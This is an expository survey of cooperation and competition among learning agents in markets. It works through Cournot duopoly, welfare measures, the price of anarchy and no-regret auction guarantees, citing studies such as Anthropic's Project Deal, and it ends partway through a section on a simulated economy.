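# Cooperation and competition among learning agents in shared markets

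## Learning agents in a shared market, and what it means for them to cooperate or compete

A learning agent is a program that changes how it acts in response to the rewards it receives. It tries actions, such as setting a price or placing a bid, and shifts towards those that have earned more. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and learning means revising that policy. The agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. In a market, the reward is usually based on the principal's own gain, such as profit for a seller or advertising value within a budget for an advertiser.

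Learning agents increasingly trade with and against one another. Economists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a market works best when each agent pursues only its own reward, when agents take account of one another's rewards, or with some mixture of the two. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "cooperate" can describe a benefit or a harm, depending on who else the market affects.

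Online advertising is the most developed case. An advertiser gives a bidding agent a budget or a return-on-spend target (a minimum value per dollar spent), and the agent bids in a series of auctions. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) cites an estimate that such agents manage more than 80% of online advertising traffic. Shopping is far behind. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts AI-driven commerce at under $50 billion this year, roughly 3% of US online sales, and forecasts nearly $300 billion by 2030.

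In *Project Deal* (2026), a small experiment in delegation at the AI company Anthropic, 69 employees each received $100 and a short interview with the company's Claude model about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval. In parallel runs, the company varied which model represented whom. A stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker one got $38 for it from the same buyer. People with the weaker agent rated their deals as no less fair. Because these agents worked from written instructions, the experiment is more about delegation than learning. *Diagon* (2026), a test market for language-model agents, is closer to a study of learning. Each agent gets tasks from its principal that it cannot carry out itself, so it has to hire other agents, which submit sealed bids. The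 agents keep written beliefs about the market and revise them as trades occur.

### Two sellers

The French economist Cournot published the oldest model of such rivalry in 1838. Marsili and Zhang present it in *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* using only school algebra. Two firms make the same product and choose at the same time how much to make. The price falls as their combined output rises.

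Let the price be 100 minus total output Q, and let each unit cost 10 to make. If seller 1 makes x₁ units and seller 2 makes x₂, then seller 1's profit is

x₁ × (100 − x₁ − x₂) − 10x₁ = x₁ × (90 − x₁ − x₂).

If seller 2's output x₂ is fixed, seller 1's profit is highest at x₁ = (90 − x₂)/2, which is its best response. Seller 2's best response is likewise x₂ = (90 − x₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each seller produces 30 units, which gives a price of 40 and a profit of 30 × 30 = 900 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

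Both sellers could earn more. Their joint profit is Q × (90 − Q), which peaks at Q = 45, so a cartel that splits the output evenly earns 1012.5 for each member. But each seller has an incentive to break the deal. If seller 2 keeps making 22.5 units, seller 1 does best by making 33.75, which raises its profit to about 1139 and lowers seller 2's to about 759. Perfect competition is the opposite extreme from a cartel. No seller is large enough to move the price, and output expands until the price just covers the cost.

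| How the sellers act | Total output Q | Price | Each seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a cartel | 45 | 55 | 1012.5 |
| Each for itself (Nash equilibrium) | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| Perfect competition | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Economists who study pricing software use the same benchmarks. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018), for instance, compares the algorithms' behavior with the collusive, Nash and competitive outputs.

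The first two rows differ because of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the one who causes it. When seller 1 makes one more unit, the price drops by 1 on everything seller 2 sells. At the Nash equilibrium, this costs seller 2 about 30, and seller 1's profit doesn't include that loss. A cartel takes the loss into account, so it produces less.

The two sellers are in a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both gain from a high price, but each would rather leave the restraint to the other. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) places such games between cooperative settings, where all agents receive the same reward, and adversarial ones, where rewards sum to zero, so whatever one agent gains another loses. Most markets fall between the two.

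### Why the surroundings keep moving

Standard methods for training a single agent assume that its surroundings follow fixed rules, so an action that worked in a given situation will, on average, work there again. This assumption fails when two sellers are both learning, because each seller's behavior is part of the other's surroundings and changes as it learns.

Suppose agents run both firms and start at the cartel output of 22.5 each. Agent 2 experiments, finds that producing 33.75 is more profitable, and switches to it, while Agent 1 keeps producing 22.5. Agent 1's profit falls from 1012.5 to about 759, although its policy, the demand for the product and the cost of making it have not changed. More generally, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change while its policy and the objective environment stay the same, because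 the other agents have updated their policies, and that this removes the guarantee that standard single-agent methods will converge.

What an agent has learned also becomes outdated as the other agents change their behavior. The best reply to 22.5 was 33.75, but the best reply to 33.75 is 28.125, and the best reply to that is about 30.9. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several reward-driven agents together), points out that two situations can look identical to an agent but call for different actions, because it can't see the others' policies. Engineers often train each agent as though the others were a fixed part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) says this is sound as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, but wrong when all the agents are learning at once.

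With two sellers, each correction is half the size of the last, and each seller's output converges to 30. But if four sellers follow the same rule and all adjust at once, each overshoot is one and a half times the size of the previous one.

Real bidding rules can produce chaos as well as overshoot. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, studied advertising agents that scale all their bids by a single multiplier to meet a return-on-spend target, in auctions where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. They proved that the multipliers can be chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially and makes long-range prediction practically impossible. This can happen with just two agents and two items if the agents adjust in large enough steps. For agents that adjust smoothly, the proof relies on a specially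 built market that imitates an electronic circuit known to be chaotic.

These proofs show what can happen, but not how often it happens in live advertising markets. A market can also be useful without settling down. Anagnostides and colleagues cite earlier results showing that closely related bidding rules guarantee at least half of the best achievable value (with value capped at what advertisers can pay), whether or not the bids converge.

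### Putting a number on cooperation

"Cooperative" has meant several things in this literature. An early comparison, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), used it for agents that share what they sense, their past episodes, or the policies they have learned. Sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but required more communication. Agents that share information can still compete for the same money, so for markets it is more useful to ask what each agent's reward contains.

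*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2016) models firms that each maximise their own profit plus a fixed fraction of every rival's profit. A fraction of 0 describes independent firms, and 1 describes a cartel. López and Vives trace the idea to the economist Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 of a coefficient of "effective sympathy". For learning agents, we call this fraction the concern weight, w. It is the weight an agent gives each other agent's payoff, where its own payoff has a weight of 1. An agent with w = 0 is purely self-interested, and an agent with w = 1 is fully cooperative.

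In the two-seller market, agent 1 now maximises its own profit plus w times seller 2's, and its best response becomes (90 − (1 + w)x₂)/2. If both agents have the same w and make the same amount, total output is

Q = 180/(3 + w).

The formula gives output of 60 at w = 0 and 45 at w = 1. At w = 0.5, output is about 51.4, the price is about 48.6, and each seller earns about 992, which is most of the extra profit available at w = 1. The formula also works for negative w. At w = −1, each agent's reward is its profit minus its rival's, so the game is purely adversarial and output rises to 90, the level of perfect competition.

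Human firms can have a positive w without anyone intending it when the same investment funds own shares in several competitors. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*, plot the average w implied by shareholdings among the 1,500 largest listed US companies. The average rose between 1985 and 2017, on an axis that runs from 0.4 to 0.7. These weights are calculated from ownership records and a theory of how managers respond to owners. Whether firms actually price that way is disputed, and several of the empirical studies they cite find little or no effect. Researchers have less to infer with a learning agent, because its designer can write w directly into the reward.

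How much concern is enough depends on the game. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add to each player's payoff a multiple α of everyone's total payoff, which amounts to w = α/(1 + α). They ask how large α must be for the outcome with the highest total payoff to become a Nash equilibrium. In a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that grows and is then split evenly, a modest α can be enough. With two players and a pot that grows by half, w = 1/3 suffices. For Cournot's sellers, α has to be infinite, because the formula for Q gives an output of 45 only when w = 1.

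### The same payoffs as a fishery

The parameter w measures only how much the agents care about one another's payoffs, but a market usually affects other people too, such as buyers.

Two boats sharing a fishing ground can face exactly the same payoffs as the sellers. Each boat chooses how many hours to fish. Fish become scarcer as the boats' total hours rise, so an hour's catch is worth 100 minus that total. An hour at sea costs 10. The boats sell into an outside market too large for their catch to affect the price of fish. If each boat acts on its own, they fish 60 hours in total and earn 900 each. If they hold back together, they fish 45 hours in total and earn 1012.5 each.

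Marsili and Zhang state that Cournot's game, extended to many players, is the "tragedy of the commons", in which users of a shared resource run it down because each bears only part of the damage. Adding boats makes the overuse worse. When nine boats each act for themselves, their total effort is 81 hours and the fleet earns 729, compared with the 2025 that the same ground could yield.

Restraint has different effects in the two settings. When the boats cut back from 60 hours to 45, they gain 225 between them, more fish stay in the water, and nobody is worse off. When the sellers cut back from 60 units to 45, they also gain 225 between them, but buyers pay 55 instead of 40 and get 15 fewer units, so total surplus (the gains of buyers and sellers together, less any harm to outsiders) falls.

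The two externalities differ in whether anyone gains what the other agent loses. An extra unit from seller 1 lowers the price of seller 2's goods, so seller 2's customers save what seller 2 loses. An extra hour of fishing by boat 1 reduces boat 2's catch, and nobody gains from that loss. Because the agents' payoffs are the same in both cases, agents trained on them would receive the same rewards, learn the same policies, and be unable to tell which case they were in.

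The definition of social welfare can hide this. Apt and Schäfer follow a common convention in game theory and define it as the sum of the players' payoffs. By that definition, the "social optimum" of the sellers' game is the cartel, because buyers are not counted as players. The convention does no harm in the boats' game, where the players are the only people involved.

Some fisheries run on this logic. *Putting Free-Riding to Work* (Heintzelman, Salant and Schott, 2008) describes Japanese crews that pool their revenue and divide it equally while each boat pays its own costs. A 1988 census counted 147 such groups. Equal shares weaken the incentive to fish hard, and skippers told interviewers that the point was to relieve crowding on the best grounds. If the two boats above signed such a contract, they would fish 40 hours in all, a little under the ideal 45, and earn 1000 each. Two sellers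 who signed the same contract would also earn 1000 each, and their customers would pay 60, more than the cartel charges. Heintzelman and colleagues likewise warn antitrust authorities that revenue-sharing partnerships can bring an industry to monopoly prices without threats or policing among the partners.

Whether cooperation among agents is good for the system around them therefore depends on who bears the externality. Other details can also change the answer. For example, if the sellers' factories polluted a river, lower output might be welcome.

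There are three views on what to do about this. The first is that each agent should serve only its own principal, under well-designed market rules. The reason, which *MarketBench* (2026) puts forward, is that markets suit local, scattered knowledge, although today's agents are poor at predicting their own costs and chances of success. The second is that each agent's reward should include concern for the other agents. Apt and Schäfer quote a similar idea from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, about teaching people to care about the welfare of others. The third is that agents should share enough interests to limit the damage they do to one another, but compete enough to keep them working. Similarly, Heintzelman and colleagues find that a fishery does best with several competing partnerships rather than one big one or none.

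## How system-wide outcomes are measured

Choosing between these three views requires a way to score the whole market, and the choice of score can determine which view is favored. In a team game, where all agents receive the same reward, researchers can report that reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that studies of mixed-motive games have no such obvious score, and that most of them report social measures in addition to the agents' rewards.

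### Combining the agents' payoffs

The most common measure is the sum of payoffs, also called utilitarian welfare. If n agents take part and agent i earns a total of Rᵢ, it is

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ.

The sum takes no account of how the agents divide the total. Rawlsian or egalitarian welfare, by contrast, is the payoff of the worst-off agent, min(R₁, …, Rₙ). Nash welfare is a product of gains,

(R₁ − d₁) × (R₂ − d₂) × … × (Rₙ − dₙ),

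where dᵢ is a baseline, such as what agent i would earn without trading. One small factor drags a product down, so two agents with gains of 5 each score 25, while gains of 9 and 1 score only 9. Nash welfare is a separate idea from Nash equilibrium, although John Nash is behind both.

These measures can give different rankings. If seller 2 breaks the cartel deal while seller 1 keeps to it, seller 2 earns about 1139 and seller 1 about 759, compared with 900 each at the Nash equilibrium. The broken deal has the higher sum (1898 against 1800) and, with a baseline of zero, the higher product (about 865,000 against 810,000), but the worse-off seller earns about 141 less than at the equilibrium.

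Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, checked how often the choice of measure matters in 1,535 two-player scenarios written to test language models. The three measures had the same best outcome in 90% of the scenarios. All the exceptions were versions of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. In these, the sum of payoffs is often the same whether one or both players hold back, while the other two measures are highest when both do. The measures may not agree as often in markets, because every scenario was a symmetric game with two choices per player, and the measures counted only the two players' payoffs.

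### Equality and sustainability

Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced a set of measures that researchers still use. Besides the sum of rewards, it includes equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient G:

G = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n × sum of all payoffs).

The numerator counts each pair twice, once in each order. In the broken cartel deal, the sellers' profits differ by about 380, which gives G = 0.1 and an equality of 0.9.

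The index has a minimum of 1/n for n agents, so with two agents it can't fall below 0.5, even if one of them takes everything. It is also undefined when nobody earns anything, as happens to sellers under perfect competition. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, so that two sellers who both earn zero count as perfectly equal. Agents can also receive equal rewards for unequal effort. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) therefore applies the same index to labour, which gives a low score to a group in which one agent does all the work and the rest share the benefit.

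Perolat and colleagues measure sustainability by the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If two boats land fish on every day of a 100-day season, the average is day 50.5. If they empty the fishing ground in the first 20 days, the average is day 10.5. This measure is weak because it depends on when the boats land fish and not on how many fish remain. Boats that stay in port for 80 days and then empty the ground would score 90.5.

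*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), in which language-model agents share a resource, measures directly how long the stock stays above a minimum level. It also reports what share of the agents' actions take more than the sustainable amount. The two sellers have no stock to run down, so measures of sustainability apply to the fishery but not to the market, even when the payoffs are the same.

### Counting the buyers

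All of the payoff measures above use the agents' own rewards, so in a market they leave out the buyers. Total surplus includes them. In the two-seller market, the buyer of the first unit would pay up to about 100, the buyer of the tenth unit about 90, and so on down to the last unit sold, which is worth just its price. Each buyer gains the difference between what the unit is worth to them and what they pay. Added up over all Q units, these gains form a triangle with an area of Q²/2. The sellers' joint profit is Q × (90 − Q), so

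total surplus = Q × (90 − Q) + Q²/2 = 90Q − Q²/2.

The price cancels out of the formula because sellers receive every dollar that buyers pay. It still determines how buyers and sellers split the surplus.

| Measure | Output 90 (perfect competition) | Output 60 (Nash equilibrium) | Output 45 (cartel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sellers' profits | 0 | 1800 | 2025 |
| Worse-off seller's profit | 0 | 900 | 1012.5 |
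| Nash welfare of the sellers | 0 | 810,000 | about 1,025,000 |
| Equality between sellers | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Buyers' gain | 4050 | 1800 | 1012.5 |
| Total surplus | 4050 | 3600 | 3037.5 |

The sum of the agents' payoffs, the lowest payoff and the product of the payoffs all rank the cartel first and perfect competition last. Total surplus, which also counts consumers' gains, reverses that ranking. A researcher who trained two pricing agents and summed their rewards, as is usual in multi-agent learning, would record the fall in total output from 60 to 45 as a gain of 225, even though total surplus falls by 562.5.

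The choice of welfare formula also matters once buyers are included. Suppose we treat the buyers as a single third party with a gain of Q²/2 and let the two sellers always split output evenly. The sum of the three gains, or total surplus, is highest at an output of 90, which is the perfectly competitive level. Their product is highest at 60, the Nash equilibrium. The smallest of the three gains is highest at 45, the cartel output, where the buyers and each seller all gain 1012.5. The exact match with these three benchmarks is a coincidence of this example. The measures differ because total surplus ignores distribution, while the other two give weight to sellers who would otherwise earn nothing.

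A company that runs a marketplace may also want to maximise its own revenue. Garrido-Merchán notes that this leads to different rules from maximising welfare.

### Comparing with a benchmark

A surplus of 3600 means little without knowing what was possible. The price of anarchy supplies the comparison:

price of anarchy = best possible welfare / welfare at the worst equilibrium.

The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. A game can have many equilibria, and the difference between the two ratios is what agents could gain by settling on a better equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán recommends computing the price of anarchy before blaming a learning algorithm for a poor result. If independently trained agents fall short of a central planner by that ratio, the cause is the game, while a larger shortfall comes from the training. A related ratio, the perversity index, compares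 a partly altruistic population with a selfish one.

The price of anarchy depends on whose welfare is counted. The two-seller market has a single equilibrium, at a total output of 60. Its price of anarchy is 1.125 whether measured by total surplus (4050/3600) or by sellers' profits (2025/1800), but the sellers would have to produce more to maximize total surplus and less to maximize their profits. With nine sellers, total surplus is within about 1% of its maximum, while the sellers could earn 2.78 times as much by acting together.

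Studies of pricing software often use a profit-gain index:

(actual profit − profit at the Nash equilibrium) / (cartel profit − profit at the Nash equilibrium).

The index is 0 at an output of 60 and 1 at 45. Perfect competition, where profit is zero, scores −8 because the two benchmark profits, 900 and 1012.5, are close together. The index measures how much sellers have gained, which isn't proportional to the harm. When both agents have a concern weight of 0.5, the index is about 0.82, but the loss of total surplus is only a little over half of what it would be under a full cartel. Calculating the index also requires knowing both benchmarks, which is easy in a simulation, where the researcher wrote the demand curve, but much harder in a live market.

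### Why the rate of cooperation is a poor substitute

A higher cooperation rate can mean lower total surplus, although some studies that report the rate treat a higher one as a better result. In the two-seller market, if a seller counts as cooperating when it makes no more than its cartel share of 22.5 units, the rate is 0% at total outputs of 90 and 60 and 100% at 45, where total surplus is lowest.

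Cooperation can also be a bad bargain when there are no buyers to harm, because someone may have to pay for it. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, studied this in the donation game. A player can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. Each gift raises the total by b − c, but a player always earns more by keeping the money, and players tend to copy those who earn more. An outside institution therefore spends θ on each cooperator, who receives aθ. If a is below 1, some of the money disappears on the way, for example in administration. Welfare is the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. With i cooperators it comes to

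i × (b − c − (1 − a)θ).

In some of their calculations, Nguyen and colleagues use a gift that is worth b = 1.2 to the recipient and costs the giver c = 0.6. Suppose half of each payment from the institution to a cooperator is lost. In a large population, a cooperator has to receive at least 0.6 to be no worse off than a player who keeps the money, so the institution must spend 1.2. The 0.6 lost per cooperator equals the net gain from each gift. If more than half is lost, a population where everyone cooperates is worse off than one where nobody does, once the institution's spending is counted.

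In another simulation, 10,000 agents on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. An institution paid cooperators who had too few cooperative neighbours. Among the payments that led to more than 90% cooperation, about 2.6 per cooperator gave the institution the lowest total cost, but 3.0 gave the highest welfare. The difference between the two payments is modest, and it is hard to judge how much better off the agents were at 3.0 because the plots rescale welfare to run from 0 to 1.

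Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, proved that the payment that maximises social welfare is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the disadvantage of cooperating. An institution that sets a high enough target for the cooperation rate can end up paying more than that. Punishment does worse in most of their examples because it costs the institution money and also destroys some of the defector's payoff. It typically raised welfare only when the benefit of cooperating was exceptionally large (25 times the cost in their demonstration).

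In their review *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same problem across a wider literature, where mechanisms that promote cooperation often impose costs on individuals or institutions. They conclude that hidden costs often affect whether welfare rises with cooperation. The simplest remedy is to report cooperation, payoffs and inequality separately, as *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* does. But Nguyen and colleagues' definition of welfare covers only the players and the institution, so even the corrected measure would need a term for buyers.

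### What satisfaction misses

Researchers can also ask the principals whether they are happy. Anthropic's Project Deal, the office marketplace described earlier, shows that their answers may reveal little.

The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every participant had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged real goods based on one of the all-Opus runs. Before learning which run was real, they saw their results from all four and filled in a survey.

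Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these gaps are not trivial. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, although the two groups of deals may have involved different goods. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

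Deals by Opus agents and Haiku agents received almost the same fairness ratings, averaging 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint, 4, means that the deal favoured neither side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, and some participants may not have cared about two or three dollars. The result is also unsurprising because people can usually tell whether a deal is better than no deal, but they can't judge whether it was a good deal without knowing what another agent would have obtained. Anthropic could measure the disadvantage only because it had sold the same items several times with different agents.

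The buyers in the two-seller market have the same problem. Everyone who pays the cartel 55 values the product at 55 or more, so they may all report being satisfied, and they can't tell from the purchase that the price would otherwise have been 40. A customer survey would also miss the people who would have bought at 40 but didn't buy at 55.

Total surplus doesn't reflect the price gap in Project Deal either. When the stronger agent got $27 more for the broken bike, the buyer paid $27 more, so the total stayed the same. Each principal's surplus has to be measured separately to detect that people with weaker agents are losing out.

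### Comparing gains between principals

Separate accounts don't settle how to weigh one principal's gain against another's. Total surplus treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. It measures a buyer's gain by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need, so a rich buyer's minor want can count for more than a poor buyer's basic need. The welfare guarantees for advertising agents mentioned earlier similarly cap each advertiser's value at what it can pay.

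Rewards are harder to compare than dollars because each agent's designer chooses the units. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten doesn't change its best choices, but it gives the agent ten times as much weight in the sum. In the example above, total profit was higher under the broken cartel deal (1898) than at the Nash equilibrium (1800). If seller 1's designer records profit in dimes instead of dollars, the sum is about 8733 for the broken deal and 9900 for the equilibrium, so the ranking flips even though the market is the same. Dimes can easily be converted to dollars, but there is no such exchange rate between one agent's reward for clicks and another's reward for fast delivery.

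Nash welfare avoids this problem because multiplying one agent's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten, which doesn't change the ranking. However, it depends heavily on the baseline, and it is zero whenever any agent gains nothing, so perfect competition scores zero however much the buyers benefit.

Measures based on the worst-off party depend on how an analyst groups people. With the buyers as one party, the worst-off party's gain was highest at the cartel's output of 45. If we divide the same buyers into two equal groups, each with half of the buyers' gain, the best output by this measure rises to 60.

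An agent can also succeed at trading without benefiting its principal. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase added to the number of deals and the total value traded, just as a useful one would have.

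## The case for self-interested agents under well-made rules

Economists who design markets generally want each agent to serve only its own principal, mainly because bids and prices make use of scattered knowledge that no planner could gather. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to markets of AI agents. They expect that no single coordinator could weigh so many people's preferences.

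On this view, self-interest leads to bad outcomes when prices leave out effects on other people, such as the delay a driver causes or the smoke from a factory. The remedy is to correct the rules with a toll, a tax or a better auction rather than change the agents. Algorithmic game theorists, who study markets and networks with the tools of computer science, also claim that even without such corrections, the results of selfish behavior in many settings can fall short of the best possible outcome by only a limited share, including when the agents are still learning.

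### Pigou's two roads

The standard example is named after the English economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel from one town to another by one of two roads. Road A is long but wide and always takes an hour. Road B is short but narrow, and takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Road B never takes longer than an hour, so every selfish driver chooses it, and they all take an hour.

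If half of them moved to road A, those drivers would lose nothing and the rest would get through in half an hour. The average travel time in hours is

x × x + (1 − x) × 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4. Because travel time is a cost, the price of anarchy here is the time at equilibrium divided by the best possible time, or 1/(3/4) = 4/3.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), a survey, credits Roughgarden and Tardos with applying the price of anarchy to selfish routing in 2002. They showed that if every delay is linear, no network of roads, however large, can have a higher price of anarchy than Pigou's two roads. A delay is linear if a road with traffic f takes af + b hours, where a and b are nonnegative constants.

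To see why, let f be the traffic on a given road when all drivers are selfish, and g the traffic on the same road under the best possible plan. Freeze every delay at its selfish level. Each driver is already on a quickest route at those delays, so moving everyone to the planned routes could not reduce the total time:

sum of (af + b) × f ≤ sum of (af + b) × g.

The left side is the total selfish time, T. The right side would be the best possible time, T*, if it used the planned delays ag + b instead of the frozen ones. On each road, using the frozen delays adds a(f − g)g to the right side. For a given f, this difference is largest when g is half of f, where it equals af²/4, which is at most a quarter of the road's selfish time. So T ≤ T* + T/4, which rearranges to T ≤ (4/3)T*. On Pigou's roads both steps hold with equality, so this small example already reaches the worst case.

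The bound depends on delays being linear. If road B's delay were x¹⁰ instead of x, so that it stayed fast until nearly full and then jammed, selfish drivers would take about 3.5 times as long as necessary. The ratio grows without limit as delays get steeper.

A toll solves the problem in either case. In the linear example, suppose road B charges a toll that drivers value at half an hour. Using road B is then equivalent to a trip of x + 1/2 hours, which matches road A's one hour when exactly half the drivers use each road. The drivers are still selfish, but they now divide themselves in the best way. They are no better off until someone returns the toll money to them, because each still bears the equivalent of a one-hour trip and the whole gain goes to toll revenue.

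Controlling traffic directly isn't obviously better. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which planners who directed most of the vehicles could not both make the scheme worthwhile for each individual and withstand competition from other planners.

### Agents that never settle

The calculation assumes that drivers have reached an equilibrium, and learning agents may never reach one, as the chaotic bidding rules described earlier show. The theory therefore asks something weaker of them. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always taking the best single action, if the other agents had done exactly what they did. Over N rounds, it is

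(1/N) × (payoff of the best fixed action − payoff actually earned).

If a bidding agent has averaged $2.00 a round and a constant bid of $5 would have averaged $2.30, its regret is 30 cents. A no-regret learner is an agent whose regret falls to zero or below over time. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos note in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) that many simple algorithms achieve this. One of them, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each action, picks actions at random in proportion to their weights, and after each round raises the weights of those that would have paid well. The agent doesn't need to know its rivals' values or methods, and other versions work even if it sees only its own payoff.

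This weaker assumption is enough for the 4/3 bound. The proof used equilibrium only to show that drivers could not gain by switching to the planned routes. No-regret drivers satisfy the same condition on average over many days, because the planned route is one of the fixed actions they compare themselves with. The rest of the proof holds for any traffic pattern, so average travel time is at most 4/3 of the best possible even if the traffic never settles. In 2009 Roughgarden noticed that many price-of-anarchy proofs follow this template and named the property behind it smoothness. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) explains that a bound proved by smoothness extends automatically from equilibria in which players make fixed choices to several broader kinds. The broadest, the coarse correlated equilibrium, describes the long-run play of no-regret learners.

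A similar argument gives an exact answer in the two-seller market. Compare what the sellers earn in each round with what each would have earned by making 30 units while the other did what it did. If total output is Q, the two alternative profits add up to 30 × (120 − Q), and the actual profits add up to Q × (90 − Q). The difference is

30 × (120 − Q) − Q × (90 − Q) = (Q − 60)².

A square is never negative, so the sellers' combined regret is at least the average of (Q − 60)². If both sellers' regret disappears in the long run, output must be close to 60 in almost every round. So in this market, two no-regret sellers can't keep output at the cartel level of 45, and any agents that collude must be learning in some other way.

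### A guarantee for first-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Bidders therefore bid less than the item is worth to them, and if they misjudge how far to lower their bids, the bidder who values the item most can lose. Welfare here is the item's value to the winner, which equals the bidders' combined payoffs plus the seller's revenue.

Roughgarden and colleagues begin with a simple proof that at most half of this welfare can be lost. Suppose the same item comes up for sale repeatedly, and let V be its value to the bidder who wants it most. Consider a round where the winning bid was p, and what this bidder would earn in it by always bidding V/2.

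- If a bid of V/2 would win, the bidder earns V/2, which is at least V/2 − p.
- If it would lose, then p must have been at least V/2. The bidder earns zero, which is again at least V/2 − p.

If the bidder has no regret, its average payoff is therefore at least V/2 minus the average price. The other bidders' average payoffs are at least zero, because they could always have bid nothing. Average welfare is the sum of these payoffs and the seller's average revenue, which equals the average price, so the price cancels and welfare is at least V/2.

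The proof works because the fallback bid of V/2 doesn't depend on what anyone else is bidding. Roughgarden and colleagues show that a stronger fallback, bidding a cent above the current price, leads to full efficiency when everyone's value is public and bids stay fixed. But an agent in a changing market doesn't know the current price when it bids. Replacing V/2 with a random bid of up to about 63% of the bidder's value raises the guarantee from a half to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

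Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, turned this into a general test. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if the bidders have fallback actions whose payoffs add up to at least

λ × (best possible welfare) − μ × (revenue),

whatever the others do. Learning agents then achieve at least λ divided by μ (or by 1, if μ is smaller than 1) of the best possible welfare. The first-price auction has λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1. An auction in which losers also pay their bids has λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, so its guarantee is a half.

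Syrgkanis and Tardos also proved that the guarantee holds when separate sellers run many such auctions at the same time without coordinating, as can happen in online markets, where an agent may bid on several platforms at once. When the auctions run one after another and a bidder values only the best item it wins, the guarantee for first-price auctions falls to about 32%.

In an example from Roughgarden and colleagues, two bidders each want one of two identical items, but each may bid on only one. Neither knows which the other will choose, so they pick at random. Half the time they pick the same item and the other goes unsold, so average welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With many bidders and as many items, the share falls towards 63%, so the general bound can't be improved for simultaneous auctions. *First Price Auction is 1−1/e² Efficient* (2022) raised the bound to about 86% for equilibria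 in single-item auctions, where this coordination problem can't arise.

The guarantee has several conditions. A bidder's payoff must be its value minus what it pays, so budgets need separate treatment. With several auctions, items must not be worth more together than apart, as a pair of shoes is. The proof for learning agents also assumes that each bidder's value stays fixed, although later work relaxed this. *Smoothness for Simultaneous Composition of Mechanisms with Admission* (2015) describes an extension to changing conditions that applies when agents keep a stricter kind of regret low and the market's best allocation changes only occasionally. It also cites evidence that some outcomes of this kind are computationally hard to learn in simultaneous auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

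The 63% guarantee is also a worst case over all possible values and bids, so it is a poor guide to a typical auction. When bidders draw their values from the same distribution, for example, the first-price auction is fully efficient at equilibrium. The more serious limit is that welfare in these proofs includes only the bidders and the seller, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

### Profit-seeking firms in a simulated economy

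In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to a whole economy when some of its firms learn to maximise profit. They started from an existing simulation with 1,000 workers, 100 firms making consumer goods, 20 making machinery, and a bank. In the original model, consumer-goods firms follow a rule of thumb, adjusting their prices towards the market average and their output towards recent demand. Brusatin and colleagues replaced between 1 and 20 of these firms with learning agents, each rewarded for its profit and heavily penalised for going bankrupt.

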